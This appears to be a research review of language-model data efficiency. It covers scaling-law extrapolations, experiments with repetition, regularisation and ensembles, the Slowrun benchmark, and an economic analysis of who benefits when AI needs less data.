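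The seven- or eightfold limit on data savings applies only to models that start from the compute-optimal split. Overtrained models allow much larger savings. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 90 billion training tokens instead of about 15 trillion, a saving of about 170 times. Most of that saving comes from undoing the overtraining. Patel guesses that leading models have around 5 trillion parameters. If one of these were trained on 40 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would still need about a fifth of the data to match it.

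### A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a typical neuron of the cortex has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, according to *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022). The low end of that range gives roughly 10^14 synapses. If each one counts as a parameter, and the model reads an adult's 200 million tokens once, training takes

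6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^23 operations

That is about a fifth of the compute that DeepMind used for Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, and a fiftieth of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed. A large company could afford many times that much compute. Storage would be harder, since the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each.

The original formula predicts a loss of 3.64 for this model, and the corrected one predicts 3.74. A loss of 3.74 is equivalent to choosing among 42 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for Chinchilla. The corrected formula predicts the same loss for a model with 54 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens, which would take about 1/260,000 as much compute.

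Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the data term, which is 1.92. The parameter term is 0.007, so a larger network could lower the predicted loss by at most 0.007. The parameter term is also small enough that a tenfold error in the synapse count, in either direction, would change the predicted loss by less than 0.01.

Chinchilla was trained on 7,000 times as much text as this imaginary model. A model with 10^14 parameters would need about 210 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, so its larger size reduces the data needed by a factor of about 7 and leaves a gap of about 1,000 times. The same model would need about 12 trillion tokens to match a 5-trillion-parameter model trained on 40 trillion tokens, which leaves a gap of about 60,000 times. If the formula is right, using more compute to train a bigger network can't close these gaps. That would take a learning method that gets more out of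 the same text.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

This example is far outside the data used to fit the formula. It has 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and a twenty-fifth as many tokens as the smallest training run. It has only two tokens for every million parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit because the losses were unusually high, up to 70% above those of models with similar compute. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Nobody knows why the losses were so high, but they are a hint that huge models given very little text could do worse than the formula predicts.

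*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that a fit extrapolates well only if its training runs cover a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios. Its fits to several datasets gave data exponents from about 0.5 to 0.9, which shows how much the constants depend on the text. With exponents that steep, making the model infinitely large would cut the data needed by only around threefold.

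The form of the equation may be wrong too. It adds the parameter and data terms separately, so making a network bigger reduces the parameter term but doesn't help the network learn faster from data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the two terms interact. On one collection of training runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds, so keeping the terms separate is probably a simplification. However, an interaction doesn't necessarily favour large models. The law that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 also linked the two terms, and the same derivation then gives a saving of only 1 + β/α, or roughly twofold when the exponents are similar.

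A more serious limit is that the formula assumes the learner reads everything once, while people reread, rehearse and think about what they have read. Qin and colleagues replace D with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is how much each is worth compared with a fresh one. η falls as repeats accumulate, so the total benefit levels off. For a text of 200 million tokens, their constants imply that repetition can add at most the equivalent of a little over 20 times as much fresh text, almost regardless of the model's size. Combined with the saving from model size, this reduces the data needed about 200-fold. This figure is rough because their largest model had 600 million parameters, but it is far better than tenfold and well short of a thousandfold.

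The formula also predicts loss, which isn't the same as skill. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) measured how often people guessed the next token correctly and what probabilities they gave, and found that they did worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large on both. So if the formula predicts a high loss for a person who has seen a lifetime's text, it isn't obviously wrong. Yet people can run businesses, and language models that predict text better than people do can still fail at simple tasks.

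The calculation is therefore good evidence that larger versions of today's models, trained on 200 million tokens, wouldn't match the loss of current models. It is weaker evidence about how much text a machine needs to become as capable as a person, because a person's abilities may not require a low loss. Average loss gives every token equal weight, including many unimportant ones.

### Could the brain simply be a very large model?

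Some people think the brain's size explains most of its data efficiency. An animal can't easily live long enough to collect a hundred times as much experience, but evolution can give it more synapses. The result would be a huge network trained on little data, which is an inefficient use of compute but makes sense when data is scarce.

In an interview with AIhub, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, counted each fixation, or pause of the gaze, as one training example, so a lifetime provides about 10 billion examples for 100 trillion synapses. He then tried training a network at the same ratio, 10,000 or more parameters per example, on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. According to Hinton, such oversized networks can work because of early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted the noise in its examples. The result suggests that so many parameters need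 not ruin learning. But recognising digits is an easy task, and the result doesn't show that the extra parameters reduce the data needed by a factor of thousands.

According to the formula, size alone explains a factor of 7 out of the 7,000 between Chinchilla's training data and an adult's 200 million tokens. The argument is much stronger if sensory experience counts as data. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 10^14 parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of all kinds, which is within Patel's range for an adult. That is close to Chinchilla's 1.97, so it would nearly close the gap with a model from 2022, though not with current ones. But it assumes that people learn as much from a token of sight or touch as from a token of text, which is hard to believe because people born blind or deafblind have ordinary intelligence.

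*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a way to trade data for computation that the formula can't test. Gwern points out that larger models have so far learned more from each example on every task, and that nobody knows where this stops. Gwern proposes training enormous networks on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, using very high learning rates (large adjustments at each step) and strong regularisation, which discourages memorising. Gwern expects such a network to perform badly until near the end of training and then to generalise much better than current models.

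The Chinchilla constants describe one family of networks trained in one way, so they can't rule this idea out. Gwern calls it speculative and suggests testing it on models with several trillion parameters. It doesn't conflict with the conclusion that size alone is not enough, because it involves a different learning method that happens to need a large network.

If the method needs a brain-sized network, the resulting AI would take little compute to train but a great deal to run. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 10^14 parameters would need 2 × 10^14 operations per token. After about 600 million tokens, running it would have taken more compute than training it.

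### Constant gains and steeper curves

A better method could improve the data term by dividing the amount of data needed by a constant G, so that a model learns as much from D tokens as a current model learns from G times D. Or it could raise the exponent β, in which case its advantage would grow with the amount of text.

If a constant gain in data efficiency makes every token count for G tokens, and each token takes no more compute to process, a developer training at the compute-optimal split gets exactly the loss that G times as much compute would have given before. If the gain instead makes the curve steeper, the equivalent compute multiplier is not fixed.

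The table compares the corrected formula with two hypothetical methods, one that gives a constant tenfold gain and one that raises β from 0.366 to 0.5. "Advantage" is how many times as much text a current model would need to do equally well. Both methods start with a tenfold advantage at a billion tokens.

| | Corrected formula | Tenfold constant gain | β raised to 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
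| Advantage at 1 billion tokens | none | 10 times | 10 times |
| Advantage at 1 trillion tokens | none | 10 times | 130 times |
| Advantage at 40 trillion tokens | none | 10 times | 490 times |
| Cut in the data term from doubling the text | 22% | 22% | 29% |
| Cut in removable loss from ten times the compute | 34% | 34% | 38% |
| Value of one more token at 1 trillion tokens | 1 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Value of one more operation at a budget of 10^25 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

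The last two rows give the drop in loss from a little more text or compute, relative to the corrected formula. With both methods, the next token lowers the loss less for a developer that already has a trillion tokens, because the learner has less left to gain. The result reverses when learners are compared at the same loss. A learner with the tenfold constant gain reaches a given loss on a tenth of the text, and its next token or operation then lowers the loss ten times as much as a current model's would.

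A steeper data curve, meaning a higher data exponent β, would save a huge amount of text but make compute only a little more effective. Once data is no longer the main constraint, the parameter term becomes the main constraint, and raising β does not reduce it. However high β went, ten times the compute would remove at most about 55% of the reducible loss unless the parameter exponent α also improved.

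Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to raise both exponents. They also noted that theory limits the data exponent to about 0.5 for training methods of this general kind. A learner that performed as well as current models at 10 million tokens, and then as well with 200 million as they do with 40 trillion, would need a data exponent of about 1.9. A steeper curve within the theoretical limit therefore can't explain the human advantage by itself. The learner would also need a large constant gain, or would have to start well ahead. Frank's finding that children get faster at learning words looks more like a steeper curve than a constant gain, but he measured vocabulary, and his numbers don't translate into an exponent for loss.

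Most past improvements seem to give the same gain at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested a statistical model in which the scaling exponents improved over time, and the estimated changes were so small that the researchers treated them as negligible. The biggest exception may be the transformer, the network design behind current language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared it with the LSTM, the design it replaced, and found that the two scale differently. The same paper treats the Chinchilla rule as a gain that grows with scale without changing an exponent. The earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues put most of any extra compute into model size, so developers who followed it wasted more compute as they scaled up.

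Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2.5-fold yearly gain in compute efficiency. Even if that rate continued and better use of data accounted for all of it, closing the remaining 60,000-fold gap to human-level data efficiency would take about twelve years. Getting there sooner would require a larger change in how models learn than past yearly progress has brought.

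## Experiments that hold data fixed and add computation

The Chinchilla formula describes models that are trained on each piece of text once. Since 2023, several research groups have instead fixed a small amount of text and spent far more computation on it than a developer normally would. Their models, trained from scratch, have matched a well-tuned standard recipe with about a quarter of the text it uses, and a weaker baseline with about a thirteenth. These savings would help a developer that is short of text, but they are a small part of the human advantage in data efficiency.

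### Going over the same text again

The simplest way to spend more computation on fixed text is to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, did this with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that for up to about four epochs, repeated text was worth nearly as much as fresh text, and that further repeats were worth less and less. Their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is

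D_eff = U · (1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first. R\* is a constant, about 15 in their fit, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Four epochs come out equal to 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen epochs to 10.5. No amount of repetition gets past 16.

In this formula, extra repetition can stop helping but can't make the model worse. In practice it often does, because a network trained too many times on the same text overfits, meaning it starts to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit, so the formula is a poor guide to heavy repetition.

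### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computation. That is also Patel's figure for the amount of language an adult has taken in. They started with the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Repetition helped a 300-million-parameter model at first and then made it worse. Enlarging the model tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss on text held back from training was about 3.75.

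The main problem turned out to be a setting called weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up, which favours patterns that recur over the details of one passage. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. For the larger models in this experiment, the best value was 3.2, about thirty times higher. With weight decay tuned in this way, every increase in size helped again, and the losses followed

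L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. By the same formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was already within about 0.04 of that, so there was little left to gain from size.

Kim and colleagues then trained an ensemble, in which several models learn separately from the same 200 million tokens and their predictions are averaged. Each model had a different random starting point and saw the text in a different order. Three 300-million-parameter models together reached a lower loss than the 3.43 the formula gives for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a text contains many clues to the next word, and each network tends to learn only a few of them, which differ depending on its starting point.

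Large ensembles did better when their members were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model. These settings overfit each member but probably make the members more different from one another. With them, the estimated loss for an ensemble of infinitely many 300-million-parameter models was 3.27. It fell to 3.17 when the models could also be infinitely large.

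The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match a loss of 3.17. This estimate is for infinitely many infinitely large models, which nobody can train, and it comes from fitting one curve to the results of other curves, each fitted to only a few points. The safer figures come from models the researchers did train. Five 1.4-billion-parameter models together matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much text, and a single model of that size matched it with 2.09 times as much.

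The saving might hold at larger scales. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves for all the recipes had nearly the same exponent (0.23 to 0.24) and floor (1.89 to 1.96). If the exponent and floor are the same, the saving is a constant factor at every scale. However, current training sets are about 25,000 times larger than the largest in the experiment.

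An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use because every member must run for each answer. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation with distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and needed an eighth of the computation to run.

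More surprisingly, a student model could outperform a single teacher of the same design. The student probably combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from the real text, somewhat like an ensemble of two models. Mixing in the real text also prevented model collapse.

The largest saving in the paper concerns an existing model learning more mathematics. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained on a huge amount of text, and continued training it on mathematical web pages. These are its average scores on three mathematics tests:

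| Further training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, published settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repetition | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, published settings | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues reported a 17.5-fold data saving. About half of the improvement over the published settings came from smaller batches (updating the parameters after less text) and repetition, but they didn't try those changes on the full 73 billion tokens. A better-tuned baseline would probably have reduced the saving. Still, this kind of learning matters most for adding a skill to a trained system, and even careful repetition of the new material helped a lot.

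### The Slowrun benchmark

The Slowrun contest addresses the same question. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much computation as they like, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs, which runs the contest, announced a tenfold saving in data from an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models with 18 billion parameters in total (*NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026). *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the saving to about 12.9-fold.

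Training every member of an ensemble from scratch wastes a lot of computation, so q0 collects many models from each training run. It divides the run into cycles of two epochs. Within each cycle, the adjustments to the parameters go from large to small while weight decay rises, and the training program saves a copy of the network at the end. The large adjustments at the start of the next cycle then move the network away from the solution it had reached. One run of 128 epochs produces 64 copies that are all fairly good but make somewhat different mistakes.

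The second component, chain distillation, improves the individual copies. Each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from its predecessor's predictions. The text gives only the word that came next, while the predecessor gives a probability for every possible word, including the plausible ones that didn't occur. Without chain distillation, the ensemble's loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028.

The last component sets how much each copy counts. Mandal and colleagues fitted weights to make the combined prediction as good as possible on about 132,000 tokens held back from training. When they used the fitted weights to choose eight copies, only two were among the eight best individually. A mediocre copy can be worth including if it is right where the others are wrong.

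With 256 epochs in total, q0 reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models that used the same number of epochs. It needed about 56 epochs to match those eight models. The 12.9-fold result used 960 epochs and a pool of 480 copies, and reached a loss of 2.987.

Slowrun converts loss into a data saving using a reference curve from nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models. The nanochat models reach a loss of 3.003 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.967 with 1.4 billion, so a loss of 2.987 corresponds to about 1.29 billion tokens, or 12.9 times the 100 million in the contest. Because the curve is nearly flat in this range, lowering the loss by 2%, from 3.048 to 2.987, raises the saving from 10 times to 12.9 times.

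The baseline is also weak at 100 million tokens, where the best nanochat model has a loss of 4.73. Mandal and colleagues report that, in their own set-up, one ordinary pass over the same number of tokens gave a loss of 3.80 and four passes gave 3.37. On the Slowrun scale, these losses already count as 2.3-fold and fourfold savings. Counted in doublings, more than half of the thirteenfold saving therefore comes from a well-tuned network and the kind of repetition that Muennighoff and colleagues recommended in 2023. The three components of q0 improve on a strong ensemble by less than a third.

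They also take a great deal of computation. The 960 epochs amount to processing 96 billion tokens, about 75 times as many as in one pass over 1.29 billion. The true compute ratio for a network of the same size is higher, because the data passes through some layers five times and training each copy also requires its predecessor's predictions. The finished ensemble must run many copies for every prediction. Distilling it into one model should reduce that computation, but Mandal and colleagues didn't test this.

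The gains carry over to tests of knowledge and reasoning. On three standard tests, average accuracy rose to the level the nanochat models reach with about 16 times as much text. On one of them, a set of easy school-science questions, most with four options, the largest ensemble answered 49% correctly. It was trained on about as many words as a child hears in roughly the first decade of life.

### Whether to repeat the text or enlarge the model

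Most developers have a limited compute budget, so when they are short of text, they have to choose between training for more epochs and training a larger model. Three scaling laws from 2026 lead to different conclusions about this choice.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

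L = E + A / N^α + B / (U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

The data term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, but every extra epoch adds a penalty. The penalty increases with model size and decreases with the amount of distinct text, and the constant P sets its overall scale. A more flexible version, in which each further epoch does more damage than the last, fits better. It implies that beyond a certain budget, developers should repeat the text less and use a larger model.

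Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice by training the models chosen using different scaling laws. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs. Its perplexity was 20.4, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20.4 equally likely options. The law from Muennighoff and colleagues gave a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven epochs, which had a perplexity of 19.3. The new law gave a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs, which had the lowest perplexity, 17.7.

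Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite in 2023, smaller models trained for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the basic Chinchilla constants. The 2023 paper took these from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and they fitted its own single-epoch runs poorly. Its terms for repetition and excess size then compensated for the error. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the paper's own single-epoch runs, its data also favoured larger models.

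But the right number of epochs depends on weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant by about 70%. With 250 million distinct tokens and 10^19 operations, the optimum under the law was 3 billion parameters and two epochs with ordinary weight decay, and 1 billion parameters and six epochs with strong weight decay. The smaller model, trained for more epochs, did clearly better, scoring 20.3 against 23.1 (lower is better). So some of the advice against repetition applies only when there is too little regularisation.

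Under the law from Qin and colleagues, repetition never does harm, but the most it can add, relative to the original text, falls as the amount of text grows. The limit is about 20 times the original text for 200 million tokens, about twice for 60 billion tokens and a compute-optimal model, and only about 15% for 40 trillion tokens and a model of Patel's assumed size. The last figure is extrapolated from runs with at most 30 billion distinct tokens and 600 million parameters, so it could be badly wrong. If it is even roughly right, a developer that has used most of the world's text can't gain much more by training on it again.

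They also compared repeating text with training on paraphrases written by another model. Paraphrasing was better for very small models and when text was scarce, while repetition was better for larger models with more text. The comparison favours paraphrasing because it leaves out the computation needed to write the paraphrases. They expect the familiar advice to use four epochs to suit only models of around 3 billion parameters trained on close to the compute-optimal amount of text.

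Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned the number of epochs, the weight decay and the learning rate separately for each combination of model size and data. They found that a larger model loses more from a shortage of text than a small one does, which makes sense because the small one couldn't have used all the text anyway. The Chinchilla formula can't represent this, since its terms for parameters and data are separate. Their replacement, called SoftQ, is

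L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The sum inside the brackets depends mostly on whichever is scarcer, parameters or text, and ρ sets how sharply it shifts from depending on one to depending on the other. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with 100 to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the results of runs with 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

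SoftQ can't be used to choose the number of epochs, because Xu and colleagues had already chosen the best number for every run. The other two laws give conflicting values for repeated text when a model has plenty of distinct text per parameter. Under the law with an overfitting penalty, repetition does such a model little harm, so a repeat is worth nearly as much as fresh text. Under Qin and colleagues' law, repeats are worth least for such a model. But both laws imply that repetition becomes less useful as developers scale up text and model size in proportion. In the penalty law, this is because the harm from each repeat stays the same while the benefit of more text shrinks.

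None of these laws is safe to extend to trillions of tokens. SoftQ puts the lowest possible loss at about 0.31 and Kim and colleagues' curves put it at about 1.9, although both fit models trained on a few hundred million tokens of similar web text. Halving the removable loss of a very large model takes 256 times as much text according to SoftQ, but only about 20 times as much according to Kim and colleagues' curves.

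### More training signal from the same material

Researchers can also make new exercises from the same text instead of repeating it unchanged. Xu and colleagues hid random words in a second copy of each passage and trained the model to predict the next word from what was left. The model can't rely on having memorised the exact passage, because part of it is missing. At 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, adding this method to strong weight decay lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. With 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimated that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

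They also reported that accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing gives 50%, so this 10-point gain isn't good evidence of better understanding.

Earlier research had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, beat ordinary models when text was scarce. The experiments by Xu and colleagues help explain why. With the usual weight decay, they reproduced the result, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly regularised model.

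Hiding words also works when the amount of training text is close to what a child encounters. The best-scoring entry in the 2024 round of BabyLM, where models train on at most 100 million words, combined next-word prediction with filling in hidden words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* also reported a strong relationship between an entry's training computation and its score. Entries differed in many other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but it agrees with the experiments on web text.

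An essay that Steven Byrnes discussed on LessWrong describes several more methods of this kind and argues that most ways of closing the gap with humans will use more total computation. One example is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. Ordinary training treats each document separately, so the model does not learn directly from the fact that two documents cover the same idea. Yang and colleagues first search the training text for pairs of similar documents. They then train a model to write one document in a pair from the other, and use it to write new documents based on the rest of the collection.

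These experiments used models of 3 billion and 6 billion parameters and up to 1 trillion training tokens, much closer to real development than the other experiments here. The method beat simple repetition and achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question-answering that 20 times as much distinct text would have given. Accuracy rises more slowly as text is added, and most of the improvement may come from the first few multiples of the original amount, so 60% of the improvement isn't equivalent to having 12 times as much text.

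Before training a model on text, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 160 million tokens from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a local rule. Each sequence followed a different rule, so predicting later steps required inferring the rule from earlier ones. The model then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as it did without this training. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text instead was less effective. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. This suggests that the model had learned a general ability to infer rules from context.

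This resembles the compact inheritance that might help people learn quickly, and it saves computation as well as text. But a 1.5-fold gain is a very small part of the human advantage in data efficiency.

The largest savings in data come from learned world models, networks that predict what will happen after each possible action. A system can practise on these predictions, so it needs less experience of the real task. EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. It uses its world model to look ahead before acting, and goes back over old experience as the network improves. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29. It still did badly on some games where rewards are rare and take long exploration to find. A person's prior knowledge, for example that keys open doors,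 is especially useful in those games.

Dreamer 4, from Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It built a simulator of the game from the recordings and practised inside it, without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier systems trained on 100 times as much data. The simulator kept most of its ability to predict the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours showed which keys the player had pressed.

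Byrnes doesn't think such results show human-like data efficiency. If a program plays 40 million games of chess against itself, he thinks that number matters even if only 100 of those games had to involve the real rules. People have far less time for imagined practice, and someone replaying a memory isn't paying attention to anything else. This is a good objection to treating these programs as models of how people learn, but it matters less to a developer with plenty of chips and little data, who can let a machine practise for thousands of simulated years.

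The main difficulty for such a developer is building the simulator. Minecraft has fixed rules and thousands of hours of recordings. But nobody has yet demonstrated a learned simulator of, say, a legal practice that is accurate enough for an AI to learn the work inside it.

### Why the savings don't multiply

The table lists the main results. "Data saved" is how many times as much data the baseline would need to do equally well.

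| Method | Data saved | Extra computation | Scale tested | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four epochs | 3.7 times | Four passes over the text | Up to 9 billion parameters | One pass |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.1 times | A larger model, eight passes | 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens | Standard recipe with tuned repetition |
| Strong weight decay, five models | 3.75 times measured; 5.17 in the limit for unlimited models | Five large models, many passes each | 1.4 billion parameters each, 200 million tokens | Standard recipe with tuned repetition |
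| Ensemble for mathematics | 17.5 times | Eight models, repeated text | 3 billion parameters each, 4 billion tokens | Published settings, 73 billion tokens |
| q0 | 12.9 times | 960 passes, and many copies to run | 1.8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | Small nanochat models |
| Hidden words | 1.3 times | A second training pass for each batch | Up to 1.4 billion parameters, 400 million tokens | Strong weight decay |
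| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 60% of the gain from 20 times the text | Training a generator and writing new documents | 3 and 6 billion parameters, up to 1 trillion tokens | Repeated text |
| Dreamer 4 | About 100 times | Building a simulator and practising in it | 2,500 hours of Minecraft | Earlier Minecraft systems |

These figures should not be multiplied together. Multiplying the savings from q0, the mathematics ensemble and hidden words would give about 290 times, close to the lowest estimates of the human advantage. But q0 and the mathematics ensemble both get much of their saving from repetition and ensembles, so multiplying them counts those gains twice. The savings are also measured against different baselines. For example, q0 looks thirteen times better than a small nanochat model but is only 1.3 times better than a good ensemble.

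Two data savings can reasonably be multiplied if researchers measured the second on top of the first. Xu and colleagues added hidden words to models that already had strong weight decay. Kim and colleagues estimate that weight decay alone cuts the data needed by a factor of 2.29 for a model of unlimited size, so the two together should cut it by a factor of about three. Adding an ensemble might help less than usual, because ensembles and hidden words both counteract overfitting.

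Even the best of these results leaves most of the gap open. A training set of 40 trillion tokens is 400,000 times as large as Slowrun's 100 million, a difference of between 18 and 19 doublings. The q0 result covers fewer than four of those doublings, and two of them come from four ordinary passes over the data with a well-tuned network. Progress has also slowed. Q Labs reached a tenfold data saving within a few weeks, mostly with known techniques, and q0 then added less than half a doubling.

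## Economic analysis of who gains when less data is needed

If AI needed less data, a small company with few records could build products that only a company with huge datasets can build today. The biggest AI companies might then face more competition, but they could also apply the same method to their larger datasets. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) analysed both effects. The paper came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford before chatbots were a large business, so the market of 2025 and 2026 is a reasonable test of its analysis.

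### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker and colleagues model a system's performance as a function, f(d), of the amount of data it learns from. They assume that more data always helps, with diminishing returns past some point, and they leave out the cost of computation. A gain in data efficiency changes f(d) to f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d, so the system performs as if it had learned from more data than it did.

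Greater data efficiency reduces the data needed to reach a given level of performance, which lets new firms enter (the access effect). It also raises the performance achievable with a given dataset, which helps everyone, including the leader (the performance effect).

Who benefits more depends partly on the form of g. Transferring knowledge from another task or a simulator is roughly like giving every firm the same number of extra examples, so g(d) = d + c. A method that gets more out of each example multiplies the data, so g(d) = a · d. The constant gain in the scaling-law calculations is multiplicative.

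### A small firm and a leader with the same new method

Suppose the error rate on some task is 1/√d, where d is the number of training examples. A small firm has 100 examples and the leader has 10,000. A new method, available to both, makes each example as useful as 100 were before.

| | Small firm, before | Small firm, after | Leader, before | Leader, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
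| Average tasks done before an error | 9 | 99 | 99 | 999 |
| Chance of 500 steps without an error | almost 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 61% |

Suppose customers want 99% of their invoices filed correctly but won't pay more for higher accuracy. The new method lets the small firm meet that standard and enter the market. The leader's product already met it, so the leader gains nothing from the method and now faces a competitor.

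Now suppose both firms sell an agent that carries out jobs of 500 steps, where one mistake ruins the job. The small firm's agent still fails more than 99% of the time, while the leader's goes from nearly useless to finishing most jobs. Only the leader's agent is good enough to sell, even though its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point and the small firm's rose by nine. Tucker and colleagues make the same point with the average number of tasks completed before an error, which is p/(1 − p) when each task succeeds with probability p. This average grows about tenfold with each extra nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, so value need not level off as accuracy approaches its ceiling.

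If the gain were additive, the small firm would do much better. With 10,000 extra examples each, the small firm's error rate would fall to 1% and the leader's to 0.7%. A pretrained model that anyone can download has roughly this effect. A steeper learning curve would favor the leader, because its benefit grows with the amount of data a firm has.

### Competition, privacy and misuse

Tucker and colleagues conclude that the intuition that small firms will catch up is only partly right. Large companies often earn more from the same improvement. A recommendation system that raises engagement by 5% is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a million. In a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales, a method that every firm has leaves the ranking unchanged. If a product needs a minimum level of performance, as a self-driving car does, a gain that lifts only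 one or two firms over that threshold makes the market more concentrated.

The clearest gains are in fields where even the leader has little data. Only a limited number of fragments of an ancient language survive, and medical tests and robot trials are expensive. Better data efficiency makes new applications possible in these fields, and no one starts far ahead.

The effect on privacy depends largely on how much one more piece of data is worth. Tucker and colleagues say that a multiplicative gain raises this marginal value and an additive gain lowers it, but the claim about multiplicative gains is too general. In the example above, one more piece of data now lowers the leader's error rate by only a tenth as much as before, because few errors remain, but it lengthens the average run between errors by ten times as much. Companies might therefore pay more or less for data depending on which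 of these improvements their customers value.

Companies have more reason to collect personal data if the marginal value of data rises, and less if it falls. Privacy could still suffer in the second case, because the data companies already hold would reveal more about each person. For example, a shop might be able to infer a pregnancy from fewer purchases. Companies would also have more reason to refuse requests to delete the data they have.

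Misuse also becomes easier as data requirements fall. By 2020, one system could make a deepfake from as few as 32 video frames, and deepfakes would be much less of a problem if each one took thousands of hours of footage. But defenders gain too, since a tool that helps attackers find security flaws can also help developers fix them before release. Tucker and colleagues therefore don't predict the net effect, which depends on the field and on how quickly people adopt the defences.

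They also expected that needing less data would improve safety in some ways and worsen it in others. Smaller datasets contain fewer rare cases, so a system could pass its tests and then fail on something unusual. But careful human feedback is among the most expensive kinds of data, and a system that needed less of it would be easier to supervise.

### Expert data and licences

Public text gives AI companies little advantage over one another, since anyone can get trillions of tokens of filtered web text. A company could instead gain an advantage from data it has to buy or negotiate for, such as expert demonstrations, practice environments for reinforcement learning, and private records.

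In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel expects yearly revenue at firms that sell expert data and practice environments to grow soon from billions of dollars to tens of billions. He gives no source for either figure. He does cite job advertisements in which these firms recruit legal experts to write realistic due-diligence reports for mergers, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files.

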